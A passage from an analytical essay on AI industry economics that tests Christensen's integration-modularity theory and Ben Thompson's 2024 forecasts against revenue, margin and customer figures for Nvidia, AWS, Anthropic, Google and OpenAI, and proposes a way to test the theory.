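| Cloud | Amazon Web Services, July–September 2025 | $33.0 billion | $11.4 billion (operating income) | 35% |
| Models | Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $1.62 billion (adjusted operating income) | 10% |

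The three measures of profit differ, and Anthropic's is the most favorable because it leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares. Under standard accounting rules, Anthropic lost $80 billion in those six months, mostly because the estimated value of notes that investors could convert into shares changed. Still, the gap between Nvidia and Anthropic is far too large to come from accounting differences.

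Profits from applications are harder to establish because many of the companies are private or also sell other products. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, about twice investors' valuation of the company in November 2025. That price reflects what SpaceX expected to gain, so it doesn't establish how much Cursor earned.

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic collected less than 70 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it had $11.6 billion of revenue against $5.6 billion of computing costs. Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue as gross profit in the autumn and expected 71–72% in the following quarter. Anthropic's position had improved greatly while Nvidia's had barely weakened, whereas the conservation of attractive profits predicts that one would gain as the other lost. Baldwin's idea of bottlenecks fits better, as it did for Nvidia, TSMC and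 ASML.

The rule might still prove right once growth slows. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of its computing contracts by value, or roughly $441 billion, but its customers can leave. If cheap models become good enough for most of its customers, Anthropic's revenue could fall while its costs stay fixed, and the companies that own the computers would keep more of the money.

### Thompson's forecast

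Ben Thompson's 2024 Stratechery article *AI Integration and Modularization* applied Christensen's theory to the AI industry early enough that its forecasts are worth checking. Thompson reasoned that if AI could transform all of computing, developers would need every possible gain in efficiency, which would give Google's integrated chips, models and products the advantage. But he doubted this, and expected models to become commodities because they would differ too little, with most of the value going to platforms where developers don't need to care which model they use.

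| Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' own chips will not seriously threaten Nvidia | Right so far |
| Buyers will treat models as commodities | Right for some routine work, wrong for the strongest models |
| Companies that serve everyone within one layer will gain more than vertically integrated ones | Mixed |

His forecast about Nvidia has held up well. According to secwatch.observer, the largest cloud companies and internet firms, several of which design their own chips, bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre products in a single quarter. Nvidia might have sold more if its customers had not designed their own chips, but those chips have not yet hurt it much.

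The forecast that models would become commodities has been less accurate. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and the number of companies paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Customers who saw models as interchangeable would have had little reason to pay so much when they could download others. Thompson himself later wrote that despite Chinese competition "the frontier labs will be fine", which is hard to reconcile with models being commodities.

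Nvidia and Anthropic, which relies on several suppliers of computing, are examples that support his preference for companies that serve a whole layer. Google, which owns every layer, is the main test case for the opposite view. Two of the five most reliable models in Kelly and colleagues' test were Google's, so integration has at least not held it back. But the other three were from OpenAI, which built its business largely on Nvidia's chips in other companies' data centres, so the test cannot show that owning every layer gave Google an advantage.

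### Which observations can decide anything

The division of work between strong and cheap models fits Christensen's theory. The order in which developers standardized interfaces also fits, since they standardized the connection to tools before the connection between model and harness. The high profits in neighbouring layers count against his rule about profit. The early spread of MCP counts against a strict version of the life-cycle claim, but not against a version that treats each interface separately.

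Vertical integration in AI is consistent with almost any theory of why companies integrate. Companies have bought suppliers, customers and one another to get scarce computing power, escape competitors, reach more users and sometimes design things together. A defender of Christensen could take any of these purchases as a sign that AI is not yet good enough, and could also take an end to them as a sign that it now is.

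The spread of Chinese models is better evidence about disruption than about modularity. Cheap newcomers are taking routine work while established companies earn most from demanding customers, which resembles the early stages of the disruption Christensen described in the steel industry. But Qwen is a large general network, like the closed models it competes with. When Airbnb picks Qwen, it chooses a cheaper general model, which it may use in either a unified agent or a set of separate services.

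Almost none of the market data bear on the choice between unified agents and separate, composable services. Christensen's theory predicts that buyers will move to separate services once they stop paying extra for the strongest model. A researcher could test this by picking one kind of work, such as handling insurance claims, and recording every few months how much extra buyers pay for the strongest model and whether they use one agent or several services. The theory would gain support if the extra payment disappeared and buyers then moved to separate services. If they moved to a cheaper unified agent instead, overshoot would have lowered the price without changing the architecture.
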